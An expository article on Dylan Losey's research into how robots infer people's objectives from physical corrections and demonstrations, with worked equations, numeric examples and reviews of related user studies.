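# Dylan Losey on learning what people want from how they interact with robots

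## What Losey claims and the ideas behind it

Dylan Losey is a roboticist at Virginia Tech who studies how robots can learn what people want from how people handle and correct them. He and his co-authors often use the example of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm holds the mug so high that it would break if it slipped, so someone nearby pushes the arm down. A conventional robot yields to the push but returns to its original path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

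In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Andrea Bajcsy and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Losey and Marcia O'Malley of Rice University argued that such a robot discards information. People often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong, and such a push is evidence about what the robot should be doing. A robot that used this evidence would lower the mug and keep it low for the rest of the trip.

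Losey was then a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at Rice, and he visited a Berkeley laboratory from May to August 2017, according to Nash (2018) in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, which accompanies a podcast interview with Losey and Bajcsy. He finished his doctorate in 2018, was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford and joined Virginia Tech in 2020, according to his Virginia Tech faculty page, *Dylan Losey*. He is now an associate professor, according to his research group's staff list, Virginia Tech's *People*.

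### Disturbance or information

The older behaviour makes sense, because an arm that works beside people needs a safe response to being touched. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a journal article that extends the 2017 work, describe one kind of robot that resists the force and keeps to its path, and another that goes limp and lets the person lead. The most common method, impedance control, is between these two. The arm moves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path, so a person can pull it away and feel it pull back. With any of these methods, the robot resumes its plan when the contact ends.

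If the robot's plan was right, it should return to its planned path after a push, as when a passer-by knocks the arm. A robot that is certain of its objective has no reason to treat a shove as information, as Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains in plain language. Losey and his co-authors reject the assumption that the robot is certain. Their robot still uses impedance control to yield to the hand like a spring, for safety, but after a push it also revises its planned path based on what it has inferred.

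Losey and his coauthors have stated the claim with varying strength. Williams (2017), in *Gentle nudges teach robots to better assist us*, quotes Losey as describing the person who touches a robot as "a rational being who has a reason to interact", which, taken literally, covers every touch. The papers are more careful, though not perfectly consistent. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues wrote that interventions are "often intentional", and a few lines later reasoned as if they always were. By 2021 they had settled on the claim that when a physical interaction is intentional, it is also informative. This claim excludes accidental bumps, but the mathematics still assumes that the person's actions mean something, so a robot that applied it to an accidental bump would learn something false.

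An intentional push can still be inaccurate. Someone can push the mug down on purpose and tilt it by mistake, and a good part of the 2021 article is about this problem.

The experiments in both papers involve people pushing on a robot arm. Losey and colleagues called the work a first step in 2017. In 2021 they only suggested that learning from implicit communication applies "conceivably also to other kinds of actions that people take".

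### The concepts underneath

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores behaviour. Losey and colleagues write it as

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

where φ is a list of features, meaning measurable aspects of the task such as the mug's height above the table or its tilt, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ set how much each feature counts. The last term, in which $u_h$ is the torque the person applies and λ is a positive constant, charges the robot for human effort, so that it cannot score well by letting somebody steer it through the whole job.

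The person knows θ and the robot does not. The authors expect θ to vary between people, and even from day to day for the same person, though they hold it fixed within a task. They also assume somebody has already given the robot the right list of features. A robot with no feature for height could not learn from this kind of push that height matters.

A trajectory, written ξ, is the path of robot states from the start of the task to its end. The robot adds up the score along candidate trajectories and follows the best one it can find. If the weights are wrong, it accurately carries out the wrong plan, which is how the authors explain why the arm holds the mug too high.

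Instead of learning weights, a robot could learn the corrected path directly. Losey and O'Malley (2019) took this approach in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, which also treated contact as a way for people to convey what they want. Losey and his 2021 coauthors prefer to learn an objective because it carries over to parts of the task that nobody has corrected. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that has learned to stay close to tables will also move closer to a second table further along. Changing only the path near the first table would not produce that second adjustment.

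Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary planning by starting with behaviour and looking for an objective under which it would be roughly optimal. Usually the behaviour is a set of full demonstrations, and the robot learns afterwards. Some earlier researchers had used corrections instead of demonstrations, but their robots improved only on the next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to finish the current attempt properly, while it was still holding the mug.

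To infer a set of weights from a push, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how likely a person is to act in each way given what they want. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the mug low or not to care. If a downward push is four times as likely from an owner who wants it low, one push moves the odds to four to one. If the robot instead treats pushes as random, a downward push is equally likely from either kind of owner, and the odds stay even however often the person pushes. Formally, treating the person as a disturbance amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over their actions, though engineers seldom presented this as an assumption about people.

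Losey and colleagues replace it with a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, model taken from cognitive science and earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, a person becomes exponentially more likely to choose an action as its result gets better by their own objective. People therefore usually push in a helpful direction, but not always.

The last idea is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can observe its position and velocity but not θ. It therefore holds a belief about θ, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and updates that belief with each push it observes. Unlike a typical observation, a push also moves the arm. A robot that planned for this might rely on being pushed into place, so Losey and his coauthors have it treat the push only as information.

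Solving such a problem exactly is far too slow for a moving arm. Bajcsy and colleagues set it up to define the best response to a push, so that they could judge both impedance control and their own faster approximation against it. They say outright that they did not set it up to solve it.

### From objectives to policies

By 2025 Losey's emphasis had shifted toward the human teacher. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a review of his group's previous five years of work, he asks why robots still cannot reliably learn tasks from people after more than thirty years of research. He argues that "the human is equally important" as the learning algorithm, where most of the field looks for the answer, and that researchers should build their algorithms around how people actually teach.

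The robot also learns something different. Through most of the review it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the policy is usually a neural network. Losey keeps the letter θ but now uses it for the network's weights, which can easily confuse readers of the earlier papers. There, θ was a short, readable list of things a person cares about. The network has thousands of weights, and nobody can explain to a teacher what each of them means.

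Learning a policy doesn't require the designer to list the features in advance, as the 2017 method did. But a robot with an objective can make a new plan when it encounters the second table, whereas a policy trained on examples may do anything in a situation the examples did not cover. Losey devotes part of the review to keeping robots from drifting into such situations.

Losey's group now takes input from demonstrations, corrections, preferences between trajectories, sketches, videos and spoken language, which partly follows up on the possibility raised with "conceivably" in 2021. He treats all of these as comparisons in which the person chose one option over others, and from that choice the robot learns "what the human is optimizing for". The newer approach therefore still includes the older idea of inferring an objective, even where the end product is a policy.

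Losey sorts the work under three headings. Under "learning as control" he treats the learner as a dynamical system, the kind of thing control engineers already know how to steer. The policy is the system's state, the person's teaching is the input, and the system ought to settle on the policy the person has in mind. This gives him a test for when an update helps. Let *e* be the gap between the network's current weights and the right ones, *L* the loss that measures how badly the policy fits the person's examples, and α the size of the learning step. One step of gradient descent turns *e* into *e* − α∇*L*, and the gap shrinks when

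$$\alpha \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot \nabla L$$

So the step must head roughly towards the right weights and not overshoot them by too much. Because nobody knows the right weights beforehand, the inequality cannot be used to certify a particular robot. Losey uses it to guide the design of *L*, so that the condition holds for as wide a range of human teaching as possible, including clumsy teaching.

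"Learning as representation" begins with a question that challenges his early work. Inference is hard, he writes, so "why not let the human directly specify what the robot should do?" He proposes having the robot learn a compact code that a person can use. In one system, the code lets a person control a whole robot arm with a joystick, so that pressing right moves the joints together to pull open a drawer. In another, the person uses words and physical markers to tell the robot that the cup and the coffee machine are what matter in this task.

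Losey says that representations of this sort "remove the need for inferring tasks from humans", but in his own examples they do somewhat less. The person with the joystick has to keep steering, as he acknowledges, and when his group set out to relieve them of that, it had the robot recognise the task from the joystick inputs, which is inference again. The person with the markers still gives demonstrations, and the robot still has to infer a policy from them. The markers do help by reducing the number of explanations the robot must consider, since a demonstration alone leaves open whether the colour of the cup or the clutter on the table mattered.

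The remaining heading, "learning as communication", covers robots that show their teacher what they have and have not understood. Losey has had this aim since at least 2021, when he said in Virginia Tech's *CHCI Welcomes New Member* that his research was about how robots learn from people and how they "reveal that learning back to the people around them".

Near the end of the review he also suggests that some problems should be solved by changing the robot's hardware rather than by learning. If a robot struggles to learn complicated grasps, for example, engineers can build it a better gripper. His group took this approach with robots that feed people with limited mobility, designing a soft spoon that folds around the food.

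The group still studies how robots can infer things about people. The 2026 entries in Virginia Tech's *Publications*, the group's list of papers, include one on working out a person's field of view and reacting to it, and another on shaping what people believe about a robot over repeated encounters. The group's recent work on corrections takes a different approach. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), on which Losey is senior author, people correct a robot in words, such as "no, go higher". A language model removes details that apply only to the moment, and the robot stores the remark by the action and objects involved. In the background, the system groups related remarks, drops repetitions and contradictions, and combines them with code that has worked before into general templates, such as a function for opening doors. The robot uses these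 templates when it writes code for a new task. On tasks it had not seen before, it succeeded more often than robots that only looked up relevant past feedback.

The robot never estimates what the person values in this process. Christie and colleagues address a different fault from the one Bajcsy and colleagues described in 2017. The arm with the mug was always able to carry it lower, but it had the wrong objective. The robot in the 2026 paper understands the request to toast some food but cannot open the toaster door.

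## How a push changes the robot's objective

Losey and colleagues turn each push on the arm into a small change in the weights θ, and the robot then plans a new path with the changed weights. Computing the change takes one line of arithmetic, but deriving that line from the POMDP took several approximations. Much of the later research on corrections tries to do without one of them.

### From a push to a new plan

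Added up along a whole trajectory, the task part of the reward (leaving out the charge for human effort) becomes

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

where Φ(ξ) holds the total of each feature along the path. The robot can compute Φ for any path it might take, but it cannot compute the true R without θ, the hidden part of the POMDP's state.

The Boltzmann-rational model connects θ to what the robot can observe. In its original form it gives the probability of a push $u_h$ as

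$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\, u_r + u_h;\, \theta)}$$

Here x is the robot's state, $u_r$ is the torque from its own motors, and Q is the total reward that follows if both torques act now and the robot behaves perfectly from then on.

To find Q, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every candidate θ while a person has a hand on the arm. With seven joints and two features, the state has 16 dimensions. The authors note that recent solvers could not exactly solve a toy problem with four dimensions within a second. So they stop evaluating the push directly and evaluate the path it implies:

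$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

The robot's planned path is $\xi_r$, and $U_h$ is the person's torque at the moment of contact and zero at all other times. The constant μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. A links each point to the ones before and after it, so the push spreads into a smooth bulge while the start and the goal stay fixed. Without these links, the push would move only a single point.

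This step comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), where the robot followed the bent path for a while and then rejoined its old one. In the 2021 method, the bent path $\xi_h$ is only evidence of what the person intended. In a simulated task of keeping coffee away from a laptop, the robot that learned from the bent paths followed the preferred route by itself after four corrections. A robot that just adopted the bent paths needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

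The human model now applies to whole paths. A person is more likely to intend a path that scores well by their own θ and that does not require shoving the arm far from its plan. To turn this into a probability, the authors need an integral over every path the person might have intended, which they approximate with a Gaussian. They also assume that each push is independent of the others once θ is fixed, and they give the robot a bell-shaped prior over θ, centred on its initial guess and with variance α. The most probable θ then has a simple form, to which every push adds one term:

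$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

The hat marks an estimate. The weight on a feature goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less. In practice α is a learning rate that an engineer tunes, but the derivation implies that it should be larger when the initial weights are less certain, so that a single push moves them further.

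Finally, the robot looks for the path with the highest $\hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$ and follows it under impedance control. It replans from the start of the task. Replanning from the arm's current position would be quicker, but the plan would always pass through wherever the person was holding the arm, so the person would feel no resistance. People need that resistance to tell by feel whether the robot still plans to go somewhere else.

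### One push, in numbers

Take an invented case with two features, closeness to the table and how upright the cup is. The robot starts with θ = (0, 0.5), so it cares about a level cup and not at all about height. Its planned path has Φ(ξ_r) = (0.2, 0.9). Somebody pushes the arm down and tips the cup slightly by accident, which gives Φ(ξ_h) = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, the new weights are

$$(0,\ 0.5) + 0.5 \times (0.4,\ -0.1) = (0.2,\ 0.45)$$

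Before the push, the robot scored its own path at 0.45 and the bent one at 0.40. With the new weights, the scores are 0.445 and 0.48, so the robot now prefers the bent path, which is closer to the ground. The robot searches for the best path under the new weights, so it does not have to copy the tilt. If a low and level path with features (0.6, 0.9) is possible, it scores 0.525, higher than either of the others.

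The tilt still does some harm because it lowers the weight on keeping the cup upright from 0.5 to 0.45. One slip of this size hardly matters, but five would halve the weight, and the person would then need more pushes to restore it.

### What the robot gives up for speed

The method separates learning from acting with the QMDP approximation, in which the robot plans as if it will know θ for certain at the next timestep. Because of this assumption, the robot never acts just to gather information, for example by moving slightly to one side to see whether the person objects. Bajcsy and colleagues already expected in 2017 that robots with longer lists of features would need to gather information actively.

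The robot also keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a full belief. If it holds the same estimate after one push as after twenty, it will behave the same way, although it should be far more confident after twenty.

Losey and colleagues used a simulation to measure part of what the robot loses by keeping a single estimate. A point moved in a plane, and the slower QMDP solution considered only two possible objectives. They scored each method by its regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person behaved as the robot's human model predicted, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP solution and 0.62 for the real-time method. They call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and plain impedance control. That seems fair as far as the single estimate is concerned, but neither method explores, so the comparison doesn't measure what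 the robot loses by not exploring.

The robot also can't learn preferences about timing, such as when to move faster or slower. Losey and his coauthors write that learning these would require another way to infer the intended path, or might require going back from paths to policies.

### Learning from one feature at a time

To deal with accidents like the tilted cup, Losey and colleagues assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time. Ideally the robot would work out how changing each weight would shift the features of its best path, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the push. This is too slow to compute during a task, so they use a rule of thumb in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. They first scale the features to equal sensitivity, since otherwise the robot would be comparing centimetres with degrees.

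In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.1, so the robot ignores the tilt and updates only the first weight, ending with (0.2, 0.5). Somebody who wants to change both features can correct one and then the other. The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one, because the robot then learns only the accidental change.

The first test of updating one weight at a time used a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two rules did equally well.

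### The two user studies

In the first study, ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled robot that always returned to its plan. People used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot, and the arm did better on the feature that needed correcting. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001).

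Participants also rated the robots on a seven-point scale. For how well the robot understood what they wanted, the learning robot scored 5.10 and the impedance robot 1.70. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the scale included the statement "The robot learned from my corrections" and the impedance robot could not learn. The savings in force and time are better evidence. Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode", which fits how the robot changes its weights and replans everything after a push.

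The experimenters chose the objective. They showed each participant the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the robot to follow the desired one with as little contact as possible. They had no direct access to people's real preferences, so they could not have scored the robot against them. The study shows that people can convey a given objective to the robot by pushing its arm. It did not test whether the robot would discover what people value when nobody has told them what to aim for. The robot also had only one unknown weight to learn in each task.

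The second study compared the two update rules and had twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. The robot's objective now had three features: the length of the path, the distance to the table and the angle of the cup. The experimenters again set the target and told participants which rule the robot was using.

When both the table and the cup weights started out wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time ended with more accurate weights than the robot that updated everything. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot did better at leaving the cup alone but learned the table distance less accurately. Losey and his colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching gets more complicated, though two tasks are limited evidence for this.

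In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. Learning one thing at a time had also clearly reduced corrections in simulation, but neither the force participants used nor the time they spent pushing differed significantly between the rules.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018), which came between the two main papers, restores some of the uncertainty that the single estimate leaves out. Suppose a person pushes a robot away from a laptop that is close to a table. The push moves the arm away from both, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table. The robot should be confident that the person wants it to avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

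Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update looks almost the same as before:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + K\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

A matrix K now replaces the number α, and the robot recalculates K after each correction. The robot also keeps a covariance matrix that records the uncertainty in its estimate of each weight. K changes uncertain weights more than those the robot has already estimated well, and it is smaller when people's corrections are noisy.

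While it is learning, the robot can use the covariance to choose the starting position or arrangement of objects from which it would learn the most. It can do this in advance because the filter can predict how much uncertainty will remain after a correction without knowing what the correction will be. The robot learns nothing from a laptop far from its path, because a small correction there does not change the laptop feature. Later, when nobody is around to correct it, the robot can plan cautiously by considering its best estimate and others one standard deviation away, and planning for the least favourable. In the laptop example, it avoids the table as well as the laptop until it learns more.

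Losey and O'Malley tested this only on simulated users. To make the test harder, they had these users correct only the worst point on each path, which breaks the filter's assumption of unbiased noise. The robot still learned faster than one that applied a single learning rate to all the weights. But their robot receives corrections between attempts and can request a different layout before the next one, so the method suits rehearsal in a virtual scene better than correcting a robot that is already carrying a cup. The 2021 article kept the single estimate.

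### Corrections that depend on each other

The basic update treats every push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021, with Losey as a co-author) describes a case where this goes badly wrong. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table. A person can move only one arm at a time, so the first push steers one arm away from the patch, squeezing or stretching the bag, and the second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push concludes that the bag's shape does not matter.

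Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K corrections instead:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_h^i;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_h^i \rVert^2$$

The first sum rewards every intermediate path, with older ones discounted by δ, and the second penalizes effort. For each candidate θ, the robot compares this score with the best score anyone with that objective could have achieved with the same number of pushes. The squeeze then looks like a step towards a good result instead of a sign of indifference. Finding the best sequence is slow because the computer has to decide both when and how to push, so this is done in advance for a limited set of candidates.

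Nine people corrected the two arms in person, and the robot had to identify which of three objectives was right. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it looked only at the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. In a simpler online task with a single simulated robot, looking at the final path worked about as well as the full method, so the sequence matters mainly when people cannot fix everything at once. As in the other studies, the experimenters told participants which objective to teach.

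### Noisier teachers and missing features

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Losey, 2023) returns to the problem of clumsy pushes. The researchers keep the original update and add a second term from a small neural network. They train the network on simulated people before the robot meets any real ones. The computer draws an objective from a prior over likely ones, finds the push that would teach it best and adds random error. It then adjusts the network so that as many of these imperfect pushes as possible move the estimate towards the right weights. To test whether a push does this, the researchers use a condition they derived from stability analysis. Checking the condition requires the true weights, which a simulation can supply. Losey's 2025 review applies an inequality of the same form to policies.

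Twelve participants used the method to teach a robot arm three tasks with three or four features. Compared with the one-at-a-time rule, they spent less time correcting the arm, and it behaved better. However, the designer has to supply the prior, and in simulations where the prior was wrong, the method did no better than older ones. A network with too much influence could pull every push towards the expected objectives and prevent a person from teaching anything else, so the method caps that influence. Participants were still shown the target behaviour before each task.

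Like the 2017 method, StROL needs a complete list of features. If a person pushes the arm for a reason that is not on the list, the robot will attribute the push to the features it has. Andreea Bobu and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Dragan, had the robot give less weight to corrections that its known features explain badly (summarised in Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*). This stops the robot from learning something false, but it does not supply the missing feature. To teach the robot that feature, Bobu and colleagues later had people move the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, and trained a network on these movements.

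Even then, dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, have the person move the laptop instead, in a virtual scene, while the robot repeats the same motion. Since nothing else has moved, the correction must be about the laptop. When they put a harmless cup next to the laptop, none of their models could identify which object mattered from movements of the robot, but one could from edits to the scene. They produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

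The robot could also tell people which features it misunderstands before it requests new demonstrations, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The hypothesis is that people will then teach it better than if they only watch it make the mistake. This would restore some of the active information gathering that the real-time method gave up, though the robot would ask for demonstrations instead of corrections during the task.

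Wang and colleagues also consider when a person decides to step in, which the original update ignores. In their experiments, this timing helped a model guess, early in a correction, where the person wanted the arm to go, but it added little about finer constraints. They also report from their previous work that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. This is a problem for any method that treats a push as proof that the robot's objective is wrong.

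In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald replace the weighted sum with a neural network. They used 876 corrections from 120 people, a far larger sample than in any of the studies above, to train models of how people value a robot's behaviour before and after they intervene. The network inferred people's goals much more accurately than a weighted sum of the same features, and the combined model did about as well on people who were not in the training data. The researchers still chose the features themselves, and they have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

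## How robots misread people, and what Losey proposes

Suppose someone steers a robot arm with a joystick and spills three quarters of the coffee in the cup it is carrying. They may have wanted to empty the cup, or they may have tried to keep it level and failed. The arm's path looks the same either way, so what the robot concludes depends on its model of human behavior. The noisily rational model allows for random slips, such as the accidental corrections described earlier, but not for people who cannot do what they want or who err in the same direction every time. Losey and his co-authors have worked on both problems.

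### What a person is able to show

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, call the demonstrations a particular person could give that person's choice set. An expert's choice set may include a perfectly level cup, while a beginner's may not. The robot does not know the true choice set, $\Xi_H$, so it works with an estimate, $\Xi_R$. The Boltzmann-rational model then gives the probability of a demonstration ξ as

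$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \Xi_R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi;\theta)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi_R} e^{\beta R(\xi';\theta)}}$$

The numerator depends on how well the demonstration scores, and the denominator depends on what the robot assumes the person could have done instead. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods fill the denominator with every motion the robot can physically make.

The coffee case shows how much this matters. Suppose the person can spill only 75% or 100% of the coffee and shows the robot 75%. The robot thinks two objectives are equally likely. If *s* is the share spilled, "keep upright" gives a reward of 1 − *s* and "spill" gives a reward of *s*. With β = 5, the robot's belief depends on which spills it thinks were possible:

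| Spills the robot thinks possible | Chance of showing 75% if the goal is "keep upright" | Chance of showing 75% if the goal is "spill" | Belief in "keep upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 0.017 | 0.205 | 0.08 |
| 75, 100% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 75% only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A robot that wrongly thinks the person could have avoided spilling any coffee concludes that they like spilling it. More demonstrations strengthen this error. After three identical ones, the probability it assigns to "keep upright" falls below 0.001, while a robot that considers only the two options the person really had assigns it 0.98.

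Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this result. A robot that overestimates the person's ability can become certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates it at worst learns nothing, as in the last row of the table.

The proofs assume a perfectly rational person, who always gives the best demonstration they can. Their demonstration is the best in $\Xi_H$, so it is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, and the robot never rules out the true objective. If a larger set contains a better demonstration that the person could not give, the robot gives the true objective a probability of zero, and no later demonstration can raise it.

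The guarantee fails when people make mistakes. For example, someone who wants to empty the cup might spill only 75% by mistake, and the robot with two options would believe with probability 0.78 that they wanted it upright. Underestimating people is still the safer error in many cases, but it can lead the robot to learn something false.

People rarely demonstrate the worst they can do, because they are trying to teach the task, so a robot is unlikely to learn their full choice set just by waiting for them to show it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations.

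Their robot invents the alternatives instead, in three ways. It adds noise, bending the demonstrated path slightly as if the person had nudged the joystick by accident. It looks for a similar path that needs sparser inputs, as if the person had made less effort. And it looks for one with steadier inputs, as if they had held the joystick still for longer. To find a sparser alternative, it solves

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

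where *U* is a sequence of joystick inputs, *g*(*U*) is the path they produce, and λ sets how strongly the robot prefers fewer and smaller inputs. For steadier alternatives, the penalty is on changes from one input to the next. The robot compares the real demonstrations only with these alternatives, most of which would spill more coffee. In effect, it assumes that the person did about as well as they could.

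Ten Virginia Tech students tested this by steering a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The researchers made each of the three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the new method estimated the objective more accurately than both a method that assumed people could do anything and one that considered only noisy alternatives. Participants also rated the new method higher.

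The work is meant for assistive robots, but the participants were students with limits imposed by the experimenters. The study therefore does not show how well the invented alternatives match the abilities of someone with a disability. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that the rules for generating alternatives need tuning, perhaps separately for each environment.

### Editing the demonstrations

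In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) apply a similar idea to robots that learn a policy directly. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the teacher's action in each situation, including any mistakes. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the network output any action within a distance Δ of the one the teacher showed. If a joystick command sends an air-hockey paddle slightly wide of the puck, the permitted actions may include one that hits it.

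For each recorded state *s* and action *a*, the method minimises

$$-\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \hat\pi(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

Here *C*(*s*, *a*) is the set of permitted actions, π is the network's policy, and $\hat\pi$ is the same policy rescaled so that its probabilities over the permitted actions add up to one. The loss is smallest when the network concentrates its probability on one permitted action, which may not be the one the teacher showed. Because a network tends to produce similar actions in similar situations, it learns a smooth rule that passes close to most of the data.

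With Δ = 0, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. If Δ is too large, the network can produce the same action everywhere, regardless of what the teacher demonstrated. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale where the largest action has size 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers.

Twenty people each spent two minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey, and the researchers trained policies on between 10 and 160 seconds of the pooled data. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with any of three other methods (p < 0.001). Robots trained with one of the other methods matched the Counter-BC robots on distance travelled per hit, but only because they hardly moved and often missed.

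The method also did better in most simulations. The exception was a simulated teacher who was usually exactly right and occasionally random. With this teacher, a method that copies the most common action sometimes performed better.

Sagheb and Losey list several weaknesses of the method. If Δ is much larger than the teacher's errors, the robot can do worse than with ordinary cloning. If people pass an obstacle on either side, the robot will probably learn only one side, and if its teachers want different things, it will probably learn only one of their tasks. The method also has trouble correcting consistent mistakes, because if everybody steers slightly too far left, steering left is the simplest explanation of the data.

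### Choices under risk

People do make consistent departures of this kind when outcomes are uncertain. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), which Losey co-authored at Stanford, describes a self-driving car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver whose light is yellow. The car has to predict whether the driver will stop. A noisily rational driver most likely chooses the action with the higher expected reward, meaning the average reward over the possible outcomes.

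The researchers replace this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. A gain *R* feels like $R^a$, with *a* between 0 and 1, so doubling a prize less than doubles its appeal. Losses have a similar curve, multiplied by a constant that is greater than 1 for people who mind losing more than they enjoy winning. A probability *p* of a gain feels like

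$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. The robot then applies the Boltzmann formula to the distorted values.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, for which they would also be fined. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Most people stopped in both cases, even though accelerating was better on average when the chance of a red light was 5%.

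Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted split of choices is from the real one. Lower scores are better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. All of the advantage came from the 5% case, and the two models did equally well when the light usually turned red.

In the other experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisily rational model gives the stable tower at most an even chance, so it can't predict that most people will choose it. Prospect theory can predict this choice. With *a* = 0.8 (a value chosen here for illustration) and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower feels worth about 11 and the unstable one about 8.

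Most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3. These scores exaggerate how well the risk-aware model would predict new choices, because the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favors a model with more parameters.

The laboratory study is better evidence. Ten people built towers with the robot arm, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less, but they only marginally preferred working with it (p < 0.07).

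Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal because it earns fewer points on average, but someone who chooses it may value certainty rather than be making a mistake. The researchers didn't have to settle which was true because they gave the robot the rewards and probabilities and asked it only to predict an action. A robot trying to learn the person's objective would have to decide whether their caution was an error or part of what they wanted.

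### Can behaviour reveal both goals and errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can never determine what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A robot observes only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

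Their proof assumes the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. Several absurd explanations still fit the person's behavior. The person may want nothing and act out of pure habit. They may want exactly what they do at every moment, and so never make a mistake. Or they may want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst action for getting it.

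Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot cannot work out what a person wants just by preferring the simplest explanation of their behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together, and they find that the absurd explanations are among the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length. They argue less formally that a sensible account of a person is much longer, because it has to spell out every bias and its strength. They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it cannot learn by watching them.

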